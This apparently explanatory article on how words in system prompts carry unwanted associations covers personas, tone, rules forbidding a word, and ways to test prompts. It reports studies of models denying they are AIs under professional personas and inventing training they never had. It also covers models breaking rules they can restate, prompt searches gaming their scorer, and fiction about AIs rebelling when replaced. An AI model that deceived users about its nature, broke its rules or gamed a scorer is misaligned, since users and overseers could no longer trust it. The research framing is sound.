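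The control prompts weren't perfectly matched. Even neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, shifted the base models slightly towards female words in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23. This shift cancels out in the averages above, but it may inflate results for female concepts on their own. The prompts were also short and in English, and eight of the nine models were small, so the same percentages may not apply to a long system prompt on a leading model.

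### Roles and tone in system prompts

Most research on system prompts measures accuracy or honesty instead of similarity in meaning, so it covers a wider range of side effects than a semantic leak rate can detect.

Telling a model that it is an expert, as in "You are an expert mathematician", can make its answers less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models and found mixed effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when its prompt described a maths expert.

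Persona prompts helped with format and safety. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, and expert personas improved scores for extracting information from a text. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning but weakens its recall of facts. They also cite an earlier study that found no reliable benefit from any of 162 roles.

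Tone can also affect a model's accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight system prompts with different kinds and degrees of warmth. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's score on school maths problems fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked for warmth in every reply also lowered its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B, that prompt raised the maths score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved the medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%.

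Warmth may not have caused all these changes. Shi and colleagues think the long, detailed prompt may have helped Llama structure its reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to write out their reasoning did better on coding and science questions with any persona, even one from an unrelated field. To learn what a role or tone contributes, a developer has to compare the prompt that uses it with another of about the same length and detail.

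A role can also lead a model to invent a past. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models one of four professions and asked where their expertise came from. With no persona, or as an "AI assistant", the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. The rate fell to 60.1% with a financial advisor persona and 24.0% with a neurosurgeon persona. Some models given the neurosurgeon persona described medical school and surgical training they never had.

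These prompts assigned a human career, so a model that invents a residency is arguably playing its role well. The neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience, while the financial advisor prompt mentioned hundreds of clients. Diep tried only one wording for each profession, so the gap between the two can't be attributed to the profession alone.

Diep also tested additions to the neurosurgeon prompt. "Always prioritize honesty" raised the disclosure rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%, but "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The models could say they were AIs while keeping the role, but many apparently treated a human past as part of the role unless the prompt specifically addressed questions about their nature. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B mixed AI and human identities in one answer, "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer".

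### Identities, names and values

A political persona can change how a model judges evidence as well as how it talks. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites Dash and colleagues (2026), who found that models with political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. It also cites Park and Kim (2025), who found that a news outlet's name shifted models' ratings of an article's political bias towards the outlet's known leaning, even though the article itself was unchanged.

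Descriptions of the user also bring in associations. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on factual questions that came with a description of the person asking, though the correct answers didn't depend on who asked. Descriptions unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy on a set of biomedical questions fell by 55% of its original level. Descriptions that fitted the topic raised accuracy on that set for almost all the models.

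Small changes in wording can matter too. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice from models assigned a native-speaker persona with advice generated in the language. The persona versions used more tentative language and fewer words about power under three different wordings of the prompt. They also expressed less emotion, but this difference was less clear when the prompt described someone who "currently uses" the language.

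Some expected side effects of personas don't appear. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) gave models male, female and gender-neutral companion personas and found no significant evidence, overall, that this made their replies more stereotyped. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which the story around a task explained several times more of a model's behaviour than its persona did. A model's answers to a personality questionnaire often don't match its behaviour, so a developer who wants to know whether a persona has changed an assistant's values needs to test its decisions.

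### Whether the word "AI" evokes fictional AIs

Many system prompts tell a model that it is an AI. Many fictional AIs turn on people, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the description might evoke their behaviour as well as a helpful assistant's. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how a prompt resembling stories about scheming AIs could lead a model to continue in the same role.

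Experiments on training support parts of this idea. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models with 6.9 billion parameters misbehaved more when they were trained on more documents about misbehaving AIs. Later training removed most of the effect on personality traits. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on stories about helpful and dismissive human characters, each with distinctive traits. When a system prompt then gave the model a dismissive persona, the model showed more of the dismissive characters' other traits. A role can bring in traits from characters who resemble it, though here the researchers had deliberately trained the model on those stories.

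There is little evidence about the wording of the prompt itself. *Do Self-Perceived Superintelligent LLMs Exhibit Misalignment?*, a student project that took about four days, used a prompt to tell Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was superintelligent. The model behaved slightly worse in 30 text adventure games, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It also refused harmful requests more often, whereas the science-fiction explanation predicts that it would refuse them less often. The author warns against taking the results too seriously. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* fine-tuned two open models to claim to be artificial general intelligence and found only small differences, within the margin of error.

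AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* argues that fine-tuning matters much more than fiction, since Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. This is a good reason to doubt that the word "AI" has a large effect in ordinary conversations, but it could still have an effect in unusual situations that resemble a film plot. Imitation is also only one possible explanation for how models behave in those situations. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) instead attributes the behavior to training that rewards both compliance with users and suspicion of them.

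*Are Misaligned LLMs Acting Out Sci-Fi Stories?* proposes a more direct test. A researcher would describe the same event, such as a company replacing its AI, in dramatic or mundane language, then ask a model to write a story about it or predict what would happen. If dramatic wording produced more rebellious AIs even in the predictions, that would suggest that a story pattern was influencing answers outside fiction. The proposal reports no results. A simpler test would compare "You are an AI assistant" with "You are an assistant", keeping everything else unchanged.

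### When an association is undue

Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage as an "undue" influence, meaning that the answer is more closely related to the prompt than it would be in natural text. But the leak rate compares a model's answer only with the same model's answer to a control prompt, so it measures whether a word has an influence, not whether that influence is stronger than in natural text.

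One could object that leakage is just good prediction. Writers usually mention a detail because it will matter. A text that begins with a man's love of koalas is more likely than most to be a children's story or a joke, and eucalyptus leaves would fit either. The same applies to Henry and Michael, because a text that opens with koalas may well stay on the subject when it turns to someone else. A perfect predictor of human text could therefore have a leak rate well above 50%. Researchers could test whether models overproduce these associations by asking people to complete the same sentences and comparing the results.

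Gonen and colleagues accept that people disagree about whether leakage should be surprising. But a likely continuation can be a bad answer. When someone asks for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, the pan's colour is no reason to choose blueberries. Stories that mention a cosmetics store may feature more women, but an assistant that guesses a real customer's gender from a shop they walked past is applying that pattern to someone it doesn't fit.

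Developers can't simply remove the associations, because prompts depend on them. Smilga points out that leakage can make a text richer and more coherent. The word "Captain" can set the tax-advice assistant's tone because of the same training text that leads it to write "smooth sailing". A model that ignored these associations would treat "Captain" as a meaningless label, and the developer would have to describe the tone in full.

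Whether an association is unwanted depends on the purpose of the prompt. Nautical phrases would suit a children's game about ships, and an invented medical career would suit a character in a novel, but neither belongs in professional advice. OpenAI wanted playful language from its Nerdy personality, but not the mentions of goblins that came with it. Purpose matters even when a prompt forbids a word, since *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that answers can stay close in meaning to the word without using it.

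A leak rate doesn't reflect what a text is for, so it would be the same for a sea story that a child had asked for and a tax letter full of sailing metaphors. It could also miss arithmetic errors caused by a warm prompt, because a wrong total is no closer in meaning to "warm" than the right one.

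## Why forbidding a word can fail or backfire

The tax-advice service's rule "Do not mention our rival, Norvane" fails if the assistant mentions Norvane anyway, and backfires if the assistant mentions Norvane more often than it would have without the rule. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to know how likely the assistant was to mention Norvane before the rule was added.

### Semantic pressure

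Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant, was to produce a word before and after an instruction not to use it. Each of the 2,500 prompts had a target word, such as "bush" for "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ____". The prompts included idioms, facts, common-sense questions and sentences with less predictable endings. Rana forbade the target word in each prompt and collected 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in total.

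Rana calls the word's probability before it is forbidden its semantic pressure, P₀. This is the chance that the answer begins with the word in any of its usual spellings, such as "bush" or "Bush", but not with a longer word such as "bushes". A logistic curve relates this number to the chance that the model breaks the rule:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and applying σ gives a violation rate of about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.466 and the rate is about 39%. The table compares the curve's value at the midpoint of each range with the rates Rana observed.

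| P₀ | Prompts | Curve at the middle of the range | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The curve follows the overall trend but not its exact shape. Observed violations hardly change between the third and fourth ranges, then double in the last. Part of the gap between the curve and the observed rate in the last range may come from evaluating the curve at the range's midpoint, since the curve reaches 45% at P₀ = 1.

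The instruction fails most often with high-pressure words, but it still helps a great deal with them. Without it, a word in the top range would begin at least 80% of answers, and with it the word appears in 44%. A drop from 90% to 44% divides the odds by about 11, compared with about two for a drop from 10% to 5%.

Backfiring is more plausible when P₀ is low. The curve gives a violation rate of 5% even when P₀ is zero, which implies that forbidding a very unlikely word makes it more likely. This could be an artefact of the curve's shape, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. But Rana found that in low-pressure prompts where the model broke the rule, the instruction had raised the word's probability on average.

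"Norvane" would have low pressure in most tax questions, since little in them would lead the model to name a small competitor. The pressure may be much higher if a customer asks which other services are worth trying. The same rule could therefore be useful when a customer asks about alternatives, but a small risk in an ordinary tax question.

### Where the instruction takes effect

Among high-pressure prompts, the instruction cut the word's probability by 0.90 when the model obeyed and by 0.19 when it didn't. For example, a word that starts at 95% would fall to 5% in the first case and 76% in the second. A word with a probability of 76% will usually appear, so this difference partly restates the outcome. It doesn't explain why the instruction worked on one prompt and not on another with the same pressure.

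Rana used the logit lens to find where in the network the two outcomes diverge. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it ended at that layer. The outcomes diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers.

Each layer adds its results to a running total, so Rana could also calculate how much each part of a layer changed the forbidden word's logit. At the last layer, the MLP raised it by 9.66 in successes and 12.43 in failures. Attention lowered it by 1.18 in successes and 0.78 in failures. Both parts contributed to the failures, but the MLP accounted for most of the difference at this layer. The final layers still raised the logit of the sentence's natural ending, and in failures the opposing effect was too weak to offset this.

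These measurements show only a correlation, so Rana also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to test whether they change the result. Rana copied activations from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time, on 250 prompts.

Copying activations at any of the first 18 layers changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. At the last two layers, copying raised the probability by 0.24 to 0.38 in successes, removing much of the suppression, and lowered it by 0.11 to 0.14 in failures. The late layers therefore carry the instruction's effect whether it helps or harms. The drop in failures also fits the finding about low pressure, because the 250 prompts were spread evenly over the five ranges of P₀ and so included many unlikely words.

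### Whether naming a word primes it

A popular explanation for these failures is priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to produce it. Some priming is to be expected, because a word that has appeared once in ordinary text is more likely than usual to appear again, and a model trained to predict text learns this pattern.

The first version of Rana's paper, from January 2026, strongly supported this explanation. It attributed 87.5% of 504 failures to priming and concluded that naming the forbidden word was the main risk. It counted a failure as priming if the model's attention gave more weight to the forbidden word than to the words "do not", or if the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability.

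However, the first version didn't include a check of how often the same signs appeared when the model obeyed. In the revised version, the attention pattern appears in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it can't explain why the instruction fails. Rana found other errors, including prompts that lacked the formatting the assistant was trained on and a patching procedure that reused activations altered by earlier patches. The revised results come from new runs of every experiment, so they replace the 87.5% figure.

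The change in probability is a better test of priming. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so priming in this sense is about twice as common in failures. But in the other 73% of failures, the instruction didn't raise the word's probability. Rana concludes that most failures are better described as suppression that never takes hold in the final layers.

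Even the 27% may not all be due to naming the word. Adding any instruction changes the context, which could make a particular answer more likely for other reasons. A researcher could isolate the effect of naming the word by comparing the instruction with one of the same form that forbids an unrelated word.

Some prompts name an unwanted word and still work well. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) reports that rules such as "never use naanu, always use yān" helped models write Tulu, a language with little training text, when they tended to slip into the related language Kannada. Naanu and yān are the Kannada and Tulu words for "I". This rule also supplies the right word, so its success doesn't show what the prohibition would achieve alone.

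### The "white bear" experiments

The idea that forbidding something makes it more prominent comes from psychology. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear and found that trying to suppress the thought could make it return more often. Psychologists call this ironic rebound.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b. Their 5,000 prompts gave a topic, told the model not to mention a related word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. For example, a prompt about farm animals forbade "sheep" and continued with a sentence about cows and pigs. The distracting text was one of three kinds:

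- semantic text about the same topic
- syntactic filler, which was grammatical but had little content
- repetition of the surrounding text without the forbidden word

Mann and colleagues then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. They defined rebound as

Δ = log₂ P(word) − average log₂ P(word) after the longest distracting texts

An increase of one bit means the word's probability has doubled. The table shows the average rebound over all lengths for four of the models, with negative values counted as zero.

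| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues report that semantic text produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. That order holds for Llama, but Qwen's rebound was strongest with syntactic filler, and Bloom's was about as strong with repetition as with semantic text. gpt-oss-20b showed almost no rebound, and Mann and colleagues suggest that its different training may explain this.

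These results are hard to interpret because the baseline is the word's probability after the longest distracting text. Mann and colleagues assume that by then the instruction has lost its effect and the word is back to its natural probability. But "sheep" may be more likely soon after "Do not mention sheep" simply because the word has just appeared, and less likely after a thousand tokens of other text. The same text without the instruction would be a better baseline. The experiment included this condition, but the rebound figures don't use it as the baseline.

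The baseline also forces rebound towards zero at the longest lengths. In most cases, rebound had already fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the length range. This early drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that longer distracting text intensifies rebound.

Another weakness is that the experiment measured only log-probabilities and never had the models write answers. A rebound of 10 bits multiplies a word's probability by 1,024, but a probability that starts at one in a billion only rises to about one in a million. The model would still almost never write the word, so a rule against it can work in practice even when the rebound is large.

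Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They found that a few heads, mostly in layers 12 to 17 of 32, made the forbidden word much more likely. Rana's results point to later layers and mainly to the MLP. Neither account is likely to be complete, because the two studies used different models and prompts, and disabling attention heads can't measure what the MLPs contribute.

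*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* had Llama-3.1-8B write answers and found that forbidding a concept did not increase mentions of it. The model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of answers when the prompt didn't bring it up, 12.3% when the prompt forbade something unrelated, and 0% when the prompt forbade the concept itself.

Linear probes still detected the forbidden concept in the model's activations, more strongly than when the prompt never mentioned it but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. In a full ironic rebound, forbidding the concept would have produced a stronger signal than asking for it. The answers also moved slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. For example, answers that avoided the term "self-harm" often turned to crisis management and safety planning. This shift may not matter to a developer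 who only needs to keep a name out of the text, but it matters more when the goal is to keep out a topic.

### Longer answers

Rana's prompts invite a one-word answer, so the model has to replace the most natural answer immediately. In a longer answer, it can rephrase to avoid the forbidden word, but it also has more chances to use it.

*Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on prompts written to draw out particular terms, such as company names and extreme sports. The instruction was "Please exclude words:" followed by a list of three to nine terms. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained none of the listed terms.

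| Model | No instruction | Instruction before the request | Instruction after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 16 | 26 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 23 | 39 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26 | 25 | 70 |
| Llama3-8B | 1 | 18 | 46 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3 | 8 | 38 |

The instruction often failed, but it didn't make the terms clearly more common in any of the models. Moving it to the end of the prompt made it work better in all five, but lowered the quality of the answers. Llama3.1-8B's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 without the instruction to 0.46. Vicuna's fell from 0.44 to 0.17, so much of its apparent compliance may have come from answers of little use. These models were already old in 2025, and each condition used only a few dozen prompts.

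A more recent test uses the party game Taboo, in which a player has to describe a word without using the words most closely associated with it. The forbidden words therefore tend to have high semantic pressure. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 194 cards from the Italian edition. Gemma-3-4B followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt left out the list of forbidden words, and in 91.2% when the prompt included it.

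With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 24.7% of descriptions without the list and 72.2% with it. With both the list and reasoning, it followed them in 97.4%. Reasoning lets a model test possible descriptions before it answers, whereas Rana's model had to choose its first word immediately. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, though their tasks and models also differed.

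Candussio and colleagues also used activation steering to push Gemma away from the concepts behind the forbidden words, without listing the words in the prompt. Gemma followed the rules in only 55.7% of descriptions. Naming the words worked much better here, even though it put all of them into the context.

### Newer models

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 36 kinds of rule that code could check. The models followed a rule against using a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and still followed it 87% of the time when the prompt had eight or more rules. They followed a rule about the exact number of sentences 100% of the time when it was the only rule, but averaged 54% over all the prompts that included it.

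The word rule was among the most reliable of the 36. Vasileva attributes this to the model not having to count anything as it writes. However, the test didn't measure how likely the model was to use the forbidden words without the rule. In an essay about renewable energy, a rule against "energy" is much harder to follow than one against "volcano". The 98% success rate may therefore describe words the model was unlikely to use anyway, and Rana's small model also avoided such words about 95% of the time.

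In Vasileva's results, a rule forbidding a letter backfired when some models used the letter while restating the rule or explaining why they couldn't follow it. This accounted for 50 of GPT-5.5's 58 failures. An assistant could similarly break the rule about Norvane by telling a customer that it isn't allowed to discuss Norvane. Being better at suppressing words wouldn't prevent this if the model treats the explanation as helpful.

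The curve's numbers come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short completions, and nobody appears to have repeated Rana's measurements on a current frontier model. Researchers could estimate P₀ for a commercial model by sampling many answers without the rule, but the logit lens and activation patching require access to the model's internals. A larger model might have the same kind of curve with far fewer violations, or avoid the forbidden word by reasoning its way to another. The layer analysis also covers only the first token of each target, so it may not describe how a model avoids a long name or a phrase.

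### Prohibitions on conduct

A rule such as "Do not flatter the customer" has no single forbidden token, so a late layer that suppresses the word "bush" may play no part in following it. A developer could still estimate something like semantic pressure by counting how often the assistant flatters people when the rule is absent.

Newer models can also break broad rules even when they can still restate them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models on developing ideas over several turns and counted the conversations in which a model could restate a constraint accurately but broke it. When the conversation put pressure on the constraint, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 75.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's according to one judge model, and in 42.1% and 98.7% according to a second. The gap between the judges makes the exact rates unreliable, but both found many cases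 that forgetting couldn't explain.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a problem closer to ironic rebound in models that write out the reasoning for an answer they already have. When told not to reveal the answer, a model could avoid copying it and still build the reasoning around it. The paper argues that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear have to monitor their thoughts for one. This interpretation is by analogy, and Rana's revised results are a reason for caution, because a plausible sign of priming in that work turned out to be just as common when the instruction worked.

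Rules about conduct can also work when they name what they forbid. For example, models in the AISI workplace scenarios responded to rules against misbehaving, one of which listed deception and sabotage. OpenAI's rule against goblins in Codex falls between the two types, since it names particular words to suppress a stylistic habit.

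## How to find and remove unwanted associations

A developer can check whether a word in a prompt brings in an unwanted association by comparing the model's replies with and without the word. The same comparison shows whether a remedy has worked. Most remedies don't change the model's weights, but an association that comes from fine-tuning may take further training to remove.

### Comparing matched prompts

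In an invented case, an online shop's system prompt begins "You are the wizard of customer support", and customers complain about replies full of spells and potions. The shop can test the wording in seven steps:

1. Name the unwanted trait precisely enough that two people would score a reply the same way. Here it is any image of magic in a reply to a question that isn't about magic. The shop also writes down the effect it wants to keep, which is a warm, confident tone.
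2. Write a matched prompt that says "expert in customer support" and is otherwise identical.
3. Put the same 200 customer questions to both prompts, with the model and sampling settings of the live service.
4. Shuffle the 400 replies and have someone score them without knowing which prompt produced which.
5. Compare the two rates and calculate the uncertainty in the difference.
6. Change the wording.
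7. Test the new wording on fresh questions, for both the unwanted trait and the wanted effect.

Suppose magic imagery appears in 46 of the 200 "wizard" replies and 6 of the 200 "expert" replies. The rates are 23% and 3%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary if the shop repeated the test, is

√(0.23 × 0.77/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 0.032

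or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 14 to 26 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large.

The formula assumes that the replies are independent. Asking 20 questions ten times each would also give 200 replies, but replies to the same question tend to be similar, so the uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. Smaller effects need larger samples. If the rates were 5% and 3%, the interval would run from about −2 to 6 points, and the shop would need about 2,000 replies per prompt to narrow it to between 1 and 3 points.

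The shop also needs an interval for the wanted effect. If raters find 150 of the "wizard" replies and 148 of the "expert" replies warm and confident, the interval for the change runs from a gain of about 8 points to a loss of about 10, so the shop can't yet rule out a noticeable loss.

Matched prompts are difficult to write. "Expert" may have associations of its own, so a third prompt that says only "You work in customer support" helps separate the effects of the two words. Chen and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each sentence in their gender tests so that no result depended on one phrasing. They also found that when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete a sentence, it commented on the prompt instead in roughly a third of its responses. Repeating the concept in those comments would have looked like leakage. They gave Gemini a stricter instruction and used it with both the concept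 prompts and the controls to keep the comparison fair.

Counting magic imagery will miss side effects that nobody thought to look for, but a two-choice test can catch some of them. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word and had it write a story, then asked a second model which of two stories was written with a particular secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time. They showed every pair in both orders because some models favoured one position. In single-order trials, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time.

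The shop could show a judge one "wizard" reply and one "expert" reply to the same question, in both orders, and ask which came from a wizard. A score well above or below 50% would be evidence of an influence, since a judge who was guessing would be right about half the time.

### Testing many words at once

If the shop doesn't know which wording to use, it might test 40 alternatives. Even if none of them made any difference, testing at the usual 5% significance level would produce two false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

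Picking the word with the best score makes matters worse. Suppose all 40 words produce magic imagery in exactly 10% of replies. With 200 replies per word, the luckiest word would typically score between 5% and 6%, and would seem to have cut the magic imagery almost in half. The shop should therefore choose a word on one set of questions and test that word alone on a fresh set. In this example, its score should then return to about 10%.

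A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.125% for 40 words. Holtzman and West applied this correction and a less strict one to their results. But a correction doesn't shrink an exaggerated effect to its real size, so the fresh sample is still necessary.

### How well researchers have tested the remedies

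The only evidence for many remedies comes from related tasks. The table shows what each remedy requires and how directly researchers have tested it on unwanted associations.

| Remedy | Access required | Evidence on unwanted associations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the word | Prompt | Direct, from prompts with and without a concept |
| Forbid the association or name a substitute | Prompt | Direct, from stories with secret words |
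| Describe the wanted behaviour | Prompt | Inferred from tests of instruction following |
| Use rules, examples or a fixed format | Prompt | Direct for fixed formats, otherwise inferred |
| Search for a prompt automatically | Prompt and a scorer | Inferred from tests on forbidden terms |
| Subtract logits | Logits | Inferred from tests on roles |
| Steer or erase activations | Model internals | Inferred from a word game and other tasks |
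| Check the output and resample | Output | Inferred from other tasks |
| Train on pairs that avoid a topic | Weights | Direct for named topics |
| Inoculation prompting | Weights and training data | Direct for traits in training data, not for words in a prompt |

### Changing the wording

The simplest remedy is to replace the word. The shop lists what "wizard" was meant to achieve, writes several alternatives, and tests each for tone and imagery, using a few hundred model calls per wording. Leakage experiments show that removing a concept from a prompt changes the output, but they didn't measure whether anything useful was lost with it. The new word can also cause a new problem. In tests by Hu and colleagues, for example, expert personas lowered accuracy on knowledge questions.

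If the shop wants to keep "wizard", it can add an instruction to avoid magic. Holtzman and West's experiment is the closest test of this. They put each of 15 secret words, such as "violin" and "patience", in the system prompt with one of several instructions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a second copy of the model matched the word to the right text. The essays and jokes used the same instruction as the first column of stories.

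| Model | Story, told not to mention or hint at the word | Story, told to avoid all associations | Five-paragraph essay | Short joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

No story contained the secret word, but when the word was "violin", Sonnet wrote about a stringed instrument with a bow. Telling the models not to hint at the word, compared with only giving them the word, lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet and made no difference for Opus.

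The stronger instruction pushed most models in the opposite direction. When told to avoid every association with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

Holtzman and West count this as a failure because an observer can still detect the secret. The shop has a different aim, since a conspicuous lack of magic wouldn't bother a customer. With free guesses, the guessing models named the exact word for 45 of 210 stories under the milder instruction and only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. An instruction to avoid magic themes might therefore work well enough if the shop also checks for new oddities like the lighthouses.

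Holtzman and West also tried giving the model a decoy word to focus on. For Llama, detection of the real secret fell to 51%, but the decoy could be detected 71% of the time. The decoy had less effect on DeepSeek and Opus, and didn't redirect Sonnet. If a shop told its assistant to think of a librarian, the assistant might mention bookshelves instead of potions.

The format of the text mattered as much as the instruction. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Leakage in most essays was also close to chance, although they were nearly as long as the stories. A support reply with a fixed structure leaves fewer open choices than a story, so it may leak less. However, these secrets were single words with no role in the task, whereas a persona is supposed to influence the reply.

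Another option is to drop the persona and describe the behaviour it was meant to produce. The shop could write "Give the solution first, then explain it in a friendly tone." This makes the prompt slightly longer. The main evidence for this approach comes from tests of instruction following, such as the career trial, where a specific limit on reply length worked better than a vague one. None of these tests measured associations. A description can also fail if it leaves out part of what the persona conveyed or uses words with their own associations, such as "work wonders".

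Examples can also replace a persona. In tests on base models, the examples in a prompt affected the style of answers more than the instructions did. But a model may copy more than the writer intended. If every example solves a problem with a broken kettle, the model may mention kettles in replies about refunds. The shop should vary the subject, length and opening of its examples so that tone is the main thing they share. This advice is an inference from what models copy in other tests. Each example also makes the prompt longer.

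### When several cues carry the same association

In the invented case, 6 of the 200 "expert" replies still contained magic imagery. The imagery might have come from the shop's name, the phrase "work your magic" elsewhere in the prompt, a customer's joke or the model's training. A reply that mentions a spell also becomes part of the context, which makes later mentions more likely.

In the Bayesian account, several words can be evidence for the same kind of text. If the odds of a magical reply are 1 to 10 without any cues, and three cues each multiply the odds by 10, then the odds with all three are 100 to 1, or about 99%. Deleting one leaves odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. A developer who deletes each cue separately would conclude that none of them matters much, although deleting all three lowers the rate to 9%. It is safer to remove every suspected cue at once and then restore them one at a time.

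A prompt can cue a concept without naming it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, one set of prompts forbade a concept only by describing it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". These prompts moved the answers about as close to the concept as prompts that named it, although both shifts were small. The paper also gives the example of a model that must describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, which can avoid the word and still write about chopping and cutting boards.

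The same problem affects methods that work on a model's internal values. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Gonen and Goldberg argue that methods for removing gender bias from word vectors hide the bias without removing it. Even if one direction no longer separates male from female words, a word such as "nurse" can stay close to other words stereotyped as female.

### Searching for a better prompt

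Software can look for a better prompt by generating variations, scoring them, keeping the best and repeating the process. To discourage magic imagery, the shop can subtract a penalty from each prompt's score:

score = share of replies with the wanted tone − λ × share with magic imagery

The number λ sets how much tone the shop would give up to avoid the imagery. If λ is 2, a prompt that gives good tone in 75% of replies and imagery in 23% scores 0.29. A prompt that gives good tone in 70% and imagery in 3% scores 0.64, so the search ranks it higher.

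Li, Jiang and colleagues, whose tests of forbidden terms are described in the previous section, also developed a way to search for a short text that keeps such terms out of an answer without ruining its quality. Their work is the closest evidence for this method, but avoiding a list of terms is easier to score than avoiding a style of imagery.

A search that tries 100 prompts on 200 questions has to generate and score 20,000 replies. The scores are noisy, so the winning prompt may have scored highest partly by chance and needs a fresh test. The search may also find a prompt that gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer, as happened in the production system that Wahi describes. The shop should therefore run the final test with new questions and a scorer that wasn't used in the search.

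### Subtracting logits

The harness can also apply the contrastive formula for system prompt strength in reverse, subtracting part of the change that a cue makes to the logits instead of amplifying it. Subtracting the full difference between the "wizard" and "expert" logits from the "wizard" logits achieves little, because it leaves the "expert" logits, which the shop could get by replacing "wizard" with "expert" in the prompt.

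The method becomes useful when the contrast isolates the unwanted part of the cue. The shop can write two extra prompts that differ only in a request for magic imagery, then calculate

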